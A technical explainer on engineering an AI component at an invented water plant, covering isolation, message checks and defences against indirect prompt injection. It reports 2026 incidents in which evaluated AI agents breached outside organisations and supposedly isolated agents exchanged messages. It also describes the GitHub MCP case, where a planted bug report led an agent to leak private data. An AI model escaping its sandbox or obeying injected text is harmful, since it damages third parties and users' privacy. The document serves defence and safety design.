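The water plant does not fit the preferred design, because the AI component has to send a dose value into the control network. The component could instead recommend a dose for an operator to enter, which would also satisfy the agencies' preference for human involvement. Alternatively, the set-point service could leave each request in a staging area for the dosing controls to collect, so that nothing outside could open a connection to the controls. The value would still come from the AI component, so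 the dose limits would matter as much as before.

The invented plant uses the second arrangement. A real operator would need a good reason not to choose the first.

### Test environments that were not closed

In 2026, several AI laboratories disclosed that agents in training or testing had reached outside organisations. These cases show what happens when people rely on isolation that does not exist.

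Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). The models' instructions described an offline simulation. The test machines actually had live internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga. A harmful software package from one of the tests also ran on 15 systems, including one at a security vendor.

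*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) traced an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models, to agents in one of OpenAI's own evaluations. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been able to exchange messages. The evaluation had therefore failed to separate the agents from each other as well as from the outside world.

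Other owners learned of incidents much later. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Many organisations keep activity records for only 90 days, so an owner notified after 84 days would have six days to save the earliest records, and after four months those records would be gone. The article counts roughly 30 disclosed accounts from four laboratories between July and October, about half of which involved an outside party. Its own estimate of more than 80 is harder to assess because it does not list the cases.

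In Anthropic's case, the basic requirement was that the test machines have no route to the internet. Someone had to be responsible for meeting this requirement and for confirming before each run that it was met, for example by trying to reach an outside address and checking that the attempt failed. Telling the model that it was offline did not disconnect the machines, and may have made harm more likely, because a model that treats every system as simulated has less reason to avoid damaging one.

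### The October 2026 key practices

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable AI agents. The fullest account is in the National Law Review. The agencies expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, so they advise organisations to design controls on that assumption. On isolation, they recommend:

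- giving agents the least access they need, through a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway
- using infrastructure once and then discarding it
- keeping agents away from the software and records that monitor them
- placing "canaries", or decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes beyond its boundary
- having a way to block or stop agents quickly

Before restarting anything after an incident, organisations should check that the allowlists, monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also confirm, for instance by replaying the incident, that the strengthened controls would have caught it.

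The practices centre on the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises its operator's controls. One of the agencies' examples is moving physical equipment without authorisation. If an attacker caused the same movement through prompt injection, the agencies would count it as instructed, and therefore not as a control incident. This distinction may help investigators, but it is of little use to a plant during an incident, when nobody yet knows the cause. A gateway should block a forbidden connection whether or not an attacker caused it.

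TechRadar objects that the document is written for the organisations running the agents and leaves out the owners of the systems those agents reach. None of the affected organisations it lists was training or testing an agent at the time. It also points out that the recommended monitoring covers the model, its software, the computer and the network, but omits the accounts and access tokens a deployed agent uses to act on someone else's system.

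The criticism is partly fair. One practice tells organisations to notify those whose systems an agent compromised, and the agencies say the document may also apply to companies that deploy agents. However, notification comes after the harm, and the document gives system owners little advice on preventing or detecting it. The article advises owners to keep their own records where an agent cannot change them, and to withdraw any access an agent has gained, since a laboratory can revoke only the credentials it controls. The author's security company may benefit from this advice, but the advice follows from the incidents.

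### Protecting the tool from the AI component

Isolation needs to protect the external tools as well as the AI component. Safety standards mostly address harm that a less critical part could do to a more critical one, so they would have the water plant's engineers protect the dosing controls from the forecast service, but not the reverse. The 2026 cases show that this is too narrow. Hugging Face was attacked even though it had no safety-critical role in OpenAI's evaluation.

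The engineers therefore return to the first step of their hazard analysis. They had listed one loss, illness among people who drink the water. They now add a second, damage to another organisation's systems or data, and a requirement that follows from it:

- SR-4: The AI component must not be able to reach any outside system except the forecast service and the ticket system, whatever its software requests.

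The resulting network design gives each connection its own form of separation:

| Connection | What may pass | How the plant separates the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| Plant data records to AI component | measurements, once a minute | one-way link to a copy that the component reads |
| Set-point service to dosing controls | one requested dose | the controls collect it once a minute and accept no incoming connections |
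| AI component and forecast service | a request for the plant's water source, and the forecast | monitored gateway, at most 4 requests an hour |
| AI component and ticket system | a ticket, and the reply | monitored gateway, at most 10 tickets a day |

The dose limit and the set-point service also run on separate processors, so a fault in the service cannot change the stored maximum. The overdose protection relies on that separation, so the separation has to meet SIL 2. The gateway does not need to meet SIL 2, because the dosing controls enforce their limits even if it lets through a false forecast. SR-4 does depend on the gateway, so the engineers have to decide separately how reliable the gateway must be. If it fails and blocks everything, the component loses its warning of murky water but can still dose from the measurements.

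The request limits also protect the suppliers. A faulty component that requested a forecast a thousand times a second could slow the service for the supplier's other customers. The plant should use its own account with each supplier, so that the supplier can recognise its requests, block them and know whom to call. The component cannot alter the supplier's records, so the plant can use them as evidence.

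Isolating the AI component after something has gone wrong may be too late to stop some of its actions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that cutting off one computer may not contain an agent with access to several tools. If the plant's operators disconnect the component, the last dose stays in force until the conventional controller takes over dosing under SR-2, and a technician may already be on the way to remove a sensor. The shutdown procedure therefore has to revoke the component's credentials at each tool, switch dosing to the conventional controller at once, and hold the component's open tickets until a person has reviewed them.

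## Checking the data that tools return

Isolation removes unintended connections, but data still arrive over the connections the plant needs. Transmission can corrupt these data, for example by changing a digit or delivering a message twice. A tool can also send false data that arrive intact. Engineers can calculate how often transmission errors will go undetected, but for false data they have only a series of checks, each of which misses some errors.

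### The black channel

A black channel is a communication path that engineers assume to be unreliable, so they put all the safety measures at its two ends. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2024), the consolidated text of IEC 61784-3, defines it as a communication system containing elements with no evidence of design or validation under IEC 61508. The cables, switches and radio links between two safety devices can therefore be ordinary products.

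Railways apply the same idea under EN 50159. iTeh Standards' *EN 50159:2026* (2026) explains that the new edition sorts paths into three categories. Category 1 is a closed network with known participants, while categories 2 and 3 are open networks. Only category 3 carries a real risk of unauthorised access, for which the standard refers users to separate cybersecurity standards.

Suppose the water plant's overdose protection has a chlorine sensor that sends one reading a second to the dosing controls over the plant's ordinary network. The defences in this table come from OPC Foundation's *5.3 Safety measures*, part of a specification for safety messages between industrial devices:

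| Transmission error | Example at the plant | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | a reading of 5.0 mg/L arrives as 1.0 | checksum |
| Unintended repetition | an old reading arrives a second time | counter, time limit |
| Wrong order | two readings change places | counter |
| Loss | a reading never arrives | counter, time limit |
| Unacceptable delay | a reading arrives ten minutes late | time limit |
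| Insertion | an extra message appears among the readings | counter |
| Masquerade | a message from ordinary equipment passes for a sensor reading | counter, sender's identity, checksum |
| Wrong address | a reading arrives from another tank's sensor | sender's identity |

The counter gives each message its own number, so the receiver can detect a missing or repeated message. But it can detect a missing message only when a later one arrives, and none will arrive if the cable breaks. The receiver therefore also needs a time limit on waiting for the next message.

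When a check fails, the receiver discards the message and requests the data again. If errors become too frequent, it gives the safety function fail-safe values instead of real readings.

### How long the checksum must be

A checksum is a short number that the sender calculates from the message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. Most safety protocols use a type called a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). A corrupted message gets through if it happens to match its checksum. *LinkBo* (2025), which describes a link between computer chips, gives the rule that a CRC of *k* bits catches every burst of errors up to *k* bits long and misses 1 in 2^*k* of the longer ones.

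With that rule, the plant's engineers can make a rough calculation:

1. SIL 2 allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. They reserve one percent of this, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, for communication.
2. The sensor sends 3,600 messages an hour. If the network corrupts 1 in 10,000, that makes 0.36 corrupted messages an hour.
3. A 16-bit checksum misses 1 in 65,536 of them, which leaves about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ undetected errors per hour. This is about 550 times the allowance.
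4. A 32-bit checksum misses 1 in 4.3 billion, which leaves about 8.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. This is within the allowance by a factor of more than 100.

The calculation assumes that the engineers know the corruption rate, that the rule holds for every corrupted message, and that every undetected error is dangerous. It also covers only corruption errors on a single connection.

The one-percent figure is a recommendation in IEC 61784-3, and interpretations differ. In *Communication PFH*, PS-cE (2023), an expert on the PROFINET user forum, applies it to each connection separately. *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G* (Doebbert, Beuster and colleagues, 2022) applies it to all communication in the safety function together. If the plant's protection has one link from the sensor and another to the shut-off valve, this stricter reading leaves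 5 × 10⁻⁹ for each, and the 32-bit checksum meets the limit under both readings.

The standard's own formula, which Doebbert and colleagues reproduce, has more terms:

λ = (RR_T + RR_A + RR_M + RR_I) × m

Here λ is the total rate of undetected errors per hour and m is the number of connections. The four terms are the rates for timeliness, authenticity, masquerade and data integrity. The rough calculation covers only the data integrity term, RR_I.

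Timeliness can be the larger problem. For the worst case, engineers have to assume that every message is out of date and that the receiver can detect this only from the counter. If the counter has 32 bits and the receiver accepts one value at a time, 3,600 messages an hour give an RR_T of about 8.4 × 10⁻⁷, over 80 times the allowance. The designers then need another defence, or evidence that old messages are rarer than assumed.

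The assumed corruption rate is also high. Under the standard, engineers must assume that 1 bit in 100 is wrong unless they can prove a lower rate. At that rate, about 72% of 128-bit messages would contain at least one wrong bit. Under the simple rule, even a 32-bit checksum would miss about 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ errors an hour, which is too many to pass. The true figure could be much lower, because a well-chosen CRC catches every message with only a few wrong bits, and most corrupted messages would have only a few.

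Engineers therefore have to calculate the figure for their own checksum and message length. The IEC deleted an approximation from the standard partly because it could give optimistic results. For the 32-bit CRC in its own protocol, OPC Foundation's *9.3.1 Probabilistic considerations (informative)* reports that at most 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ of corrupted messages pass unnoticed, compared with 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ under the simple rule. The same CRC performs several orders of magnitude worse at some message lengths that the protocol does not support. Earlier models treated each wrong bit as a separate event. According to iTeh Standards (2024), an amendment that year added a model in which one fault changes several neighbouring bits.

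The OPC protocol limits the network's error rate, so the rate does not have to be known. For functions up to SIL 2, the receiver continues after an error only if the previous one happened more than six minutes earlier. Otherwise it switches to fail-safe values until an operator acknowledges the fault. The receiver can therefore keep operating with at most about ten detected errors an hour. OPC Foundation's *9.4 PFH and PFD values of a logical safety communication link* gives the resulting rate of dangerous failures as below 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

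This protection reduces availability somewhat. If the plant's network produced 0.36 errors an hour at random, two would fall within six minutes of each other about once every three days, and an operator would have to restart the link each time. The link would meet the numerical requirements of SIL 2, but the operators would want a more reliable network.

### Deliberate changes to a message

All these rates describe accidental failures. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) points out that railway safety engineering assumes random, independent failures, whereas an attacker can invent plausible data or replay a genuine message. A CRC uses no secret key, so anyone who alters a message can also calculate a matching checksum.

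Engineers need a message authentication code to detect deliberate changes. This code depends on a key that the attacker does not have. Encryption alone is not enough because, according to the draft of EN 50159 in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* (2025), it does not protect a message against corruption.

Encryption can weaken the safety argument. *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* (2022) warns that the usual checksum calculation assumes a particular pattern of random bit errors, which some security algorithms alter. With some encryption methods, for example, one wrong bit on the network becomes dozens after decryption. Engineers may then be unable to show that the checksum of a secure message meets the SIL. The paper proposes designing the safety protocol for the worst case, in which each bit is as likely to be wrong as right.

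### Where the black channel ends

The method needs a trustworthy device at each end. The IEC intends these protocols only for safety devices and warns that adding one to an ordinary device does not make it a safety device.

The plant data records could form part of the path between the sensor and the dosing controls. If the sensor attached a checksum and counter to each reading, and the records database was designed to store and forward the whole message unchanged, the dosing controls could detect any damage the database did. But if the database averaged the readings or converted their units, the checksum would no longer match and the controls would reject every message.

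The forecast company is a different case because it produces the data itself. A checksum can show that the plant received the number the company sent, but the company could have calculated that number from a broken rain gauge's readings, or calculated it yesterday and sent it today in a new message with an updated counter.

### The Schiphol accident

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine people. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The Dutch Safety Board's investigation report, *Crashed during approach* (2010), found that the left one had read −8 feet while the aircraft was still nearly 2,000 feet up.

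The autothrottle, which controls engine power, took its height from the left altimeter. It would have switched to the right one only if the left had marked its data as invalid, and the left never did. The autothrottle therefore reduced the engines to idle, as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The aircraft slowed until it was close to stalling, and the pilots reacted too late to recover.

Comparing the two altimeters would have revealed the fault, because the right-hand one was working and the autopilot was using it at the time. A better checksum would not have helped, because the altimeter system itself had sent the false height. A range check might also have missed it, since a reading slightly below zero is normal for an aircraft on the ground.

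The Board attributed the accident to more than the altimeter. The aircraft had joined its descent path late and from above, so the pilots expected low engine power at first, and they then failed to notice their falling speed. Boeing had known of similar faults and judged that pilots would notice and correct them. An operator who checks the chlorine dose once an hour is a weaker safeguard than three pilots in a cockpit, so the water plant should not assume that its operator will notice and correct such faults.

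### Checks on content

The small program that fetches the plant's forecasts can also serve as a guard, a separate mechanism that checks data or tool calls at the interface and can block them. It runs its simplest checks first, because comparing two numbers means little unless they are in the same unit.

The guard confirms that a value is a number and lies between fixed limits. If a supplier switched from milligrams to micrograms, a chlorine level of 0.5 would become 500 and fail the range check. Other unit errors can pass. For example, water at 35 °F is close to freezing, but 35 is also a possible water temperature in Celsius. Missing values can also pass, because some databases record them as 0, which is a possible chlorine level. A component that treated that 0 as a real reading would raise the dose.

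A rate-of-change check compares each value with earlier ones. It misses slow faults, as the drifting chlorine reading showed. Engineers also have to choose which earlier value to use. A guard that compares each reading with the last one it *accepted* may never let a real, lasting change through, while one that uses the last reading it *received* will reject a false value once but accept it if it repeats. One compromise is to alert an operator to a sudden change and hold the new value until several readings in a row agree.

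The **age** of a value counts from the time of the measurement or forecast, because a message can arrive promptly but contain old data. The tool therefore has to supply that time, and the guard needs a reliable clock. A value that never changes is also suspect. Real chlorine readings vary slightly, so twenty identical ones in a row suggest that the sensor or the database has frozen.

Comparison with a second source would have caught the fault at Schiphol. With only two sources, the guard can detect a disagreement but not which source is faulty. A third source lets it use the middle value, which one faulty source cannot push outside the range of the other two. The tolerance has to allow for normal differences between sources, such as those caused by the time water takes to flow from one sensor to the next.

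**Physical plausibility** checks use known relations between different quantities. At a flow of 500 cubic metres an hour, a dose of 2.0 mg/L uses 1 kilogram of chlorine an hour. If the storage tank loses 2 kilograms an hour, either a measurement is wrong or the water is getting twice the intended dose. An attacker trying to hide an overdose would have to falsify the tank's weight as well as the chlorine readings.

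An implausible value may be true. If a plausibility check discarded every chlorine reading above 4 mg/L because the plant never doses that much, it would hide the kind of overdose the protection exists to stop. A reading in the dangerous range has to trigger the safety function first, and engineers can check the sensor afterwards.

### Two sources with one origin

A second data source helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong. Two forecast companies with different maps and software can still predict a storm in the same wrong valley if both start from the same national weather model.

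Engineers can ask each supplier where its data come from, but suppliers may not know or may decline to answer. Engineers can also compare the suppliers' past errors, which does not require their cooperation. Suppose two suppliers' forecasts were each badly wrong on 20 days last year. If the errors were unrelated, both would have been wrong on the same day about once. If the engineers find 15 shared days, the second forecast adds little, because it is usually wrong when the plant needs it to catch an error in the first. This is true whether the cause is shared data or storms that are hard for anyone to predict.

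The same problem can arise inside the plant. The chlorine level on an operator's screen may seem to confirm the level in the plant's data records, even though both come from the same sensor.

An AI component can also create what looks like a second source for its own claim. For example, if it opens a ticket saying that a sensor seems to read low, and the ticket system's reply quotes the ticket, its input then contains the claim twice, once apparently from another system. Engineers can avoid this by having the ticket system return only a ticket number and a status.

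### The response to a failed check

The engineers should choose the response to each failure in advance, because the right one depends on the fault and on what the system can safely do without. Yen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Jiao*, give an example from robotics. Their design lets users adjust a robot's behaviour through ordinary software and treats the memory shared with the robot's controller as a black channel. The responses become stricter if a fault persists:

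| Fault | If it is brief | If it persists |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | discard the message and retry | safe stop |
| Repetition or wrong order | discard the message | reduced operation |
| Delay | reduced operation | safe stop |
| Loss | retry | an independent safety unit takes over |

When an update fails its checks, the controller keeps the last settings that passed. The independent unit also compares commands with preset limits, since an undamaged message can still specify too much force. After a safe stop, an operator has to confirm before the robot resumes. Yen and colleagues measured the timing of the robot's control cycle but left testing the design's fault detection to future work.

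Unlike a robot, which can usually stop, a water plant has to keep treating water. It is reasonable to keep using the last good forecast while it is within its age limit. But reusing the protection system's last good chlorine reading is dangerous, because that reading may come from just before an overdose. If the protection system's chlorine sensor fails its checks, the conventional controller takes over dosing and the operators receive an alert.

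When the guard rejects a forecast, it should report to the AI component only that no forecast is available. If it passed on the rejected number with a warning, the number could still influence the model's choice of dose.

Each check also rejects some good data. The component requests up to 96 forecasts a day. If each of five checks wrongly rejected one forecast in a thousand, the guard would discard a good forecast about every two days. The plant can tolerate that because it can dose without a forecast.

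### Checking the water-quality forecast

The forecast predicts how murky the river will be for each of the next 24 hours, in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU). The invented plant's river is usually below 10 NTU and has reached 150 in storms. Its engineers set these rules:

| Check | Rule | If the forecast fails |
|---|---|---|
| Type and range | 24 numbers from 0 to 300 NTU, for the plant's own river | discard it |
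| Rate of change | the prediction for a given hour moves by at most 50 NTU between forecasts | hold it until the next forecast, 15 minutes later, agrees |
| Age | issued within the last 3 hours | discard it |
| Second source | the prediction for the current hour is within 10 NTU of the plant's own measurement | discard it and alert the operator |
| Physical plausibility | above 30 NTU only if gauges upstream have recorded rain or the national weather service expects it | send it to the operator instead of the component |

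The upper limit of 300 is twice the highest level on record, because a limit of 150 would reject the forecast of the worst storm the plant has ever faced. The second-source rule compares the forecast with current measurements, since the plant can't measure future conditions. The last rule makes an exception for people because a landslide or a release from a dam can make water murky even without rain, and an operator can telephone to ask about these causes.

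The guard passes only the numbers to the model. It blocks any written commentary from the forecast company, because text can contain instructions as well as errors.

The engineers record the result as another requirement:

- SR-5: The AI component must not receive a forecast that has failed a check or that is more than 3 hours old.

A wrong forecast can still pass the checks. Suppose the company predicts 80 NTU for the afternoon, upstream gauges measure rain, and the storm then moves into the next valley. The numbers are in range, recent and consistent with the measurements so far, so the component may raise the dose for murky water that never arrives. SR-1 limits the harm by capping the dose at the clear-water maximum. If the company instead misses a storm, its forecast of clear water also passes. The component then has to react to the plant's measurements, and the minimum dose in SR-3 protects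 the water until it does.

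## Keeping text from tools from acting as instructions

The guard on the water plant's forecast lets only numbers through, but many tools return text, such as web pages, emails and technicians' notes. A note can arrive intact, from the right sender and in the right format, and still contain a sentence that changes what the AI component does next.

### Why a model can follow text in its data

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a database can receive the command "find this customer" separately from the customer's name, so it treats whatever is in the name field as a name, even if someone typed a command there.

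A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes how an agent's software marks each message as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool, then joins all the messages into a single string for the model to read. Developers train models to give tool results less authority than the user's request. Models usually comply, but this is a learned tendency that a sentence in a tool result can still override.

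Prompt injection can be direct, where the attacker types the text into the chat, or indirect, where the attacker plants it in something a tool will return. Only indirect injection reaches the AI component through its interface with tools.

### The GitHub case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) is the first-hand account of the GitHub leak mentioned earlier, which the researchers demonstrated on accounts they had set up. One user had a public repository for a simple game and several private repositories. Anyone can post a bug report on a public repository, and the researchers posted one that contained instructions. When the user asked an AI system running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open reports, the system read the planted one, fetched information from the private repositories, and published it in a proposed change to the game. The leaked information included the user's salary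 and a plan to move to South America.

Every part of the interface worked as designed. The MCP server returned a genuine report in the correct form, so the report would have passed a checksum or output schema check. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server. The user's application asked for approval of each tool call by default, but many users choose "always allow".

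The company recommends a rule that limits an agent to one store per session. It sells software that enforces such rules, but its argument is sound because the rule would have stopped this leak whatever the bug report contained. The weakness remained after the demonstration. mcp.directory's *GitLost* reports that in July 2026 another security company, Noma Security, used a public bug report to make GitHub's own Agentic Workflows leak private code.

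### Detectors and training

Developers can try to make injection fail more often by using a detector, a separate program (often another language model) that looks for planted instructions and removes or blocks them. They can also train the main model to ignore such instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) also lists lighter methods, such as marking untrusted text or repeating the user's task after it. All of these methods depend on a model judging text correctly, so they lower the attacker's success rate but can't guarantee that every attack fails.

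Training has made models much more resistant to prompt injection. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an internal model that searches for prompt injections that work. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection test one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier, with no loss of capability.

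The results for indirect attacks are weaker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect ones. More training data may not close this gap. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

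### Results published in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test, a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and stay hidden from the user. Some attacks succeeded against every model, and more capable models were not reliably safer. The participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt. AI companies helped design and fund the competition, and some of their staff co-wrote the paper, but so did staff of British and US government institutes.

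Most of the other figures come from the developers' own system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a comparison from Anthropic's card, and VentureBeat reports on the cards for two earlier Claude models. The figure for GPT-6 Sol is less certain because it comes from a small news site's article, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), rather than directly from OpenAI.

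| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 13 models from late 2025 | public competition | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | coding | 7.03% at one attempt, 2.09% with added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 | indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% at one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
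| Muse Spark | same benchmark as Opus 5 | 16.5% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | same benchmark as Opus 5 | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | 2.87% |

Only the three results from the shared benchmark allow a direct comparison between models. The setting can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding test, according to VentureBeat, but often failed in a graphical interface. A buyer therefore needs results for an interface like their own, but none of these tests involved a water plant.

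An attack success rate of zero also needs careful interpretation. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, a true success rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in 20. Attackers also do not choose at random, and Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks, which target a particular defence, have easily beaten defences that had reported a 0% success rate. More recently, the security company PromptArmor claimed in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks had succeeded against leading models from every provider, though it has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses.

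### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If a detector stops 99% of injection attempts, the probability that at least one of 300 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the water plant's component read the written commentary in its 96 daily forecasts, an attacker who controlled that text could make 300 attempts in just over three days.

Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't change the probability that the next will succeed. Real attempts are not independent. In a test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%.

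One likely reason is that some targets are much harder to attack than others, so a model that has resisted 50 similar attempts will probably resist the next. A calculation that treats attempts as independent therefore overstates the risk from an attacker who repeats old ideas, but it can understate the risk from one who learns from each failure. An attack that works once may also work at every plant that uses the same model.

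Even the best rate is far from what a safety function needs. If an attacker planted text in all four forecasts an hour and each attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, the component would obey about 0.008 planted instructions an hour, which is 8,000 times the SIL 2 limit. Integrity levels do not cover deliberate attacks, so this comparison gives only a sense of scale, but the gap is large enough that the overdose protection cannot rely on the model's resistance to injection.

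### Integrity labels and the Biba rule

Other defences are designed on the assumption that the model will follow some injected instructions, so they restrict what untrusted text can influence. They use information-flow control, in which software labels data and uses the labels to decide where the data may go.

The main rule is that low-integrity data must not influence high-integrity data or actions. It comes from a model that Kenneth Biba developed in the 1970s for military computers, in which each piece of data has an integrity label based on how far the system can trust its origin. In one version, a program can read low-integrity data, but its own integrity level then drops, and it can no longer do anything that requires a higher level.

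Costa and colleagues apply this to AI agents. The user's request is trusted and a public web page is untrusted. Anything derived from both is untrusted, including every later output of a model that has read the page. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks two rules:

- **Integrity:** a tool call with consequences can go ahead only if untrusted data had no influence on it.
- **Confidentiality:** a tool call can send data only to people who are allowed to read them.

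In the GitHub case, the public bug report would have made the model's input untrusted. Even if nobody had recognised the planted instruction, the integrity rule would then have blocked the proposed change, and the confidentiality rule would have kept the private data out of it.

However, the labels have to be correct. Those that Doshi and colleagues propose for MCP could be, if suppliers applied them honestly. The integrity rule also blocks a lot of useful work, because an agent that has read one email can no longer send one.

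### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft presented in 2025, tries to recover some of that work by hiding untrusted data from the model that plans the actions. It works like this:

1. A tool returns an untrusted result, such as three emails.
2. The software stores the emails and shows the planning model only a name for them, such as "result 1".
3. The planning model can pass "result 1" to another tool without seeing what it contains.
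4. If the task requires someone to read the emails, a second, quarantined model reads them. It has no tools, and the software stores its answer under a new name.
5. If the planning model needs to know the answer, the software can restrict it to a fixed form, such as yes or no.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information. An attacker can make it wrong but cannot fit an instruction into it, so a policy may allow the planning model to act on it.

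Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and a set of injection attacks. With the model GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. FIDES without the two rules let 21 through, and with them it let none through. The rules also stopped every attack when applied to a basic agent, so the benefit of FIDES lies in how many tasks it can still complete:

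| Tasks | No defence | Basic agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of about 50% of tasks across the four groups, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, reduced the loss and raised success on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

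The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels fitted the attacks perfectly. An engineer labelling a real plant's data would not know in advance where an attack would come from. The tested version also left out the fixed-form answers in step 5.

FIDES guarantees only that data do not flow directly to places the rules forbid. An observer might still learn something from the order or timing of tool calls. An injection can also corrupt the quarantined model's summary, which the agent may then send to someone. The rules also cannot prevent bad decisions. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious payment. It judged a payment suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the payment's description. The rules allowed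 this because the agent had used only trusted data.

### CaMeL

In CaMeL (2025), a privileged model writes a short program to do the task before any data is read, using only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. Other software runs the program, records where each value came from, and can check each tool call against a security policy. A quarantined model reads any untrusted text the program needs to process.

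Peters-Gill and colleagues call the resulting property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but cannot add a step to it. If the water plant's program consisted of the rule "if the forecast is above 30 NTU, raise the dose", a false forecast could make the program raise the dose but not open a ticket.

The researchers found that this protection fails when several CaMeL agents work together. In their example, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction. Because the coordinator put the summary inside its request, the messaging agent treated the planted text as part of a trusted instruction and also emailed the data to an outside address, even though each agent had followed its own rules.

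The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The tests used five models on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, with 949 attack runs for each model and set-up. Averaged across the models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, the success rate varied widely by model, from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to zero for GPT-5.5.

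Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate on 112 industrial maintenance tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered the average success rate by another 3.2 points. Developers also had to describe the format of every tool's results in advance, because the privileged model writes its program before it receives any.

For safety engineers, the averages matter less than one failure, in which an agent sometimes could not find the requested data and returned data for a different machine or period. The program had been written before this error could be seen, so it continued with the wrong data. An agent without CaMeL might have noticed the error. A defence against attackers can therefore make ordinary errors more dangerous, so the hazard analysis should cover the defence too.

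The guarantee can still fail if the software that tracks the origin of values misses indirect influence and leaves a value labelled trusted when untrusted data helped to decide it. It also does not cover tool descriptions, which both CaMeL and FIDES treat as trusted although the supplier of an external tool normally writes them.

### Design patterns for agents

CaMeL is one of a wider set of designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six. They are based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

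| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | little through tools, but the agent cannot react to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | the model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | change the content of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
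| Dual model | one model has tools but sees no untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | corrupt the text that passes between them |
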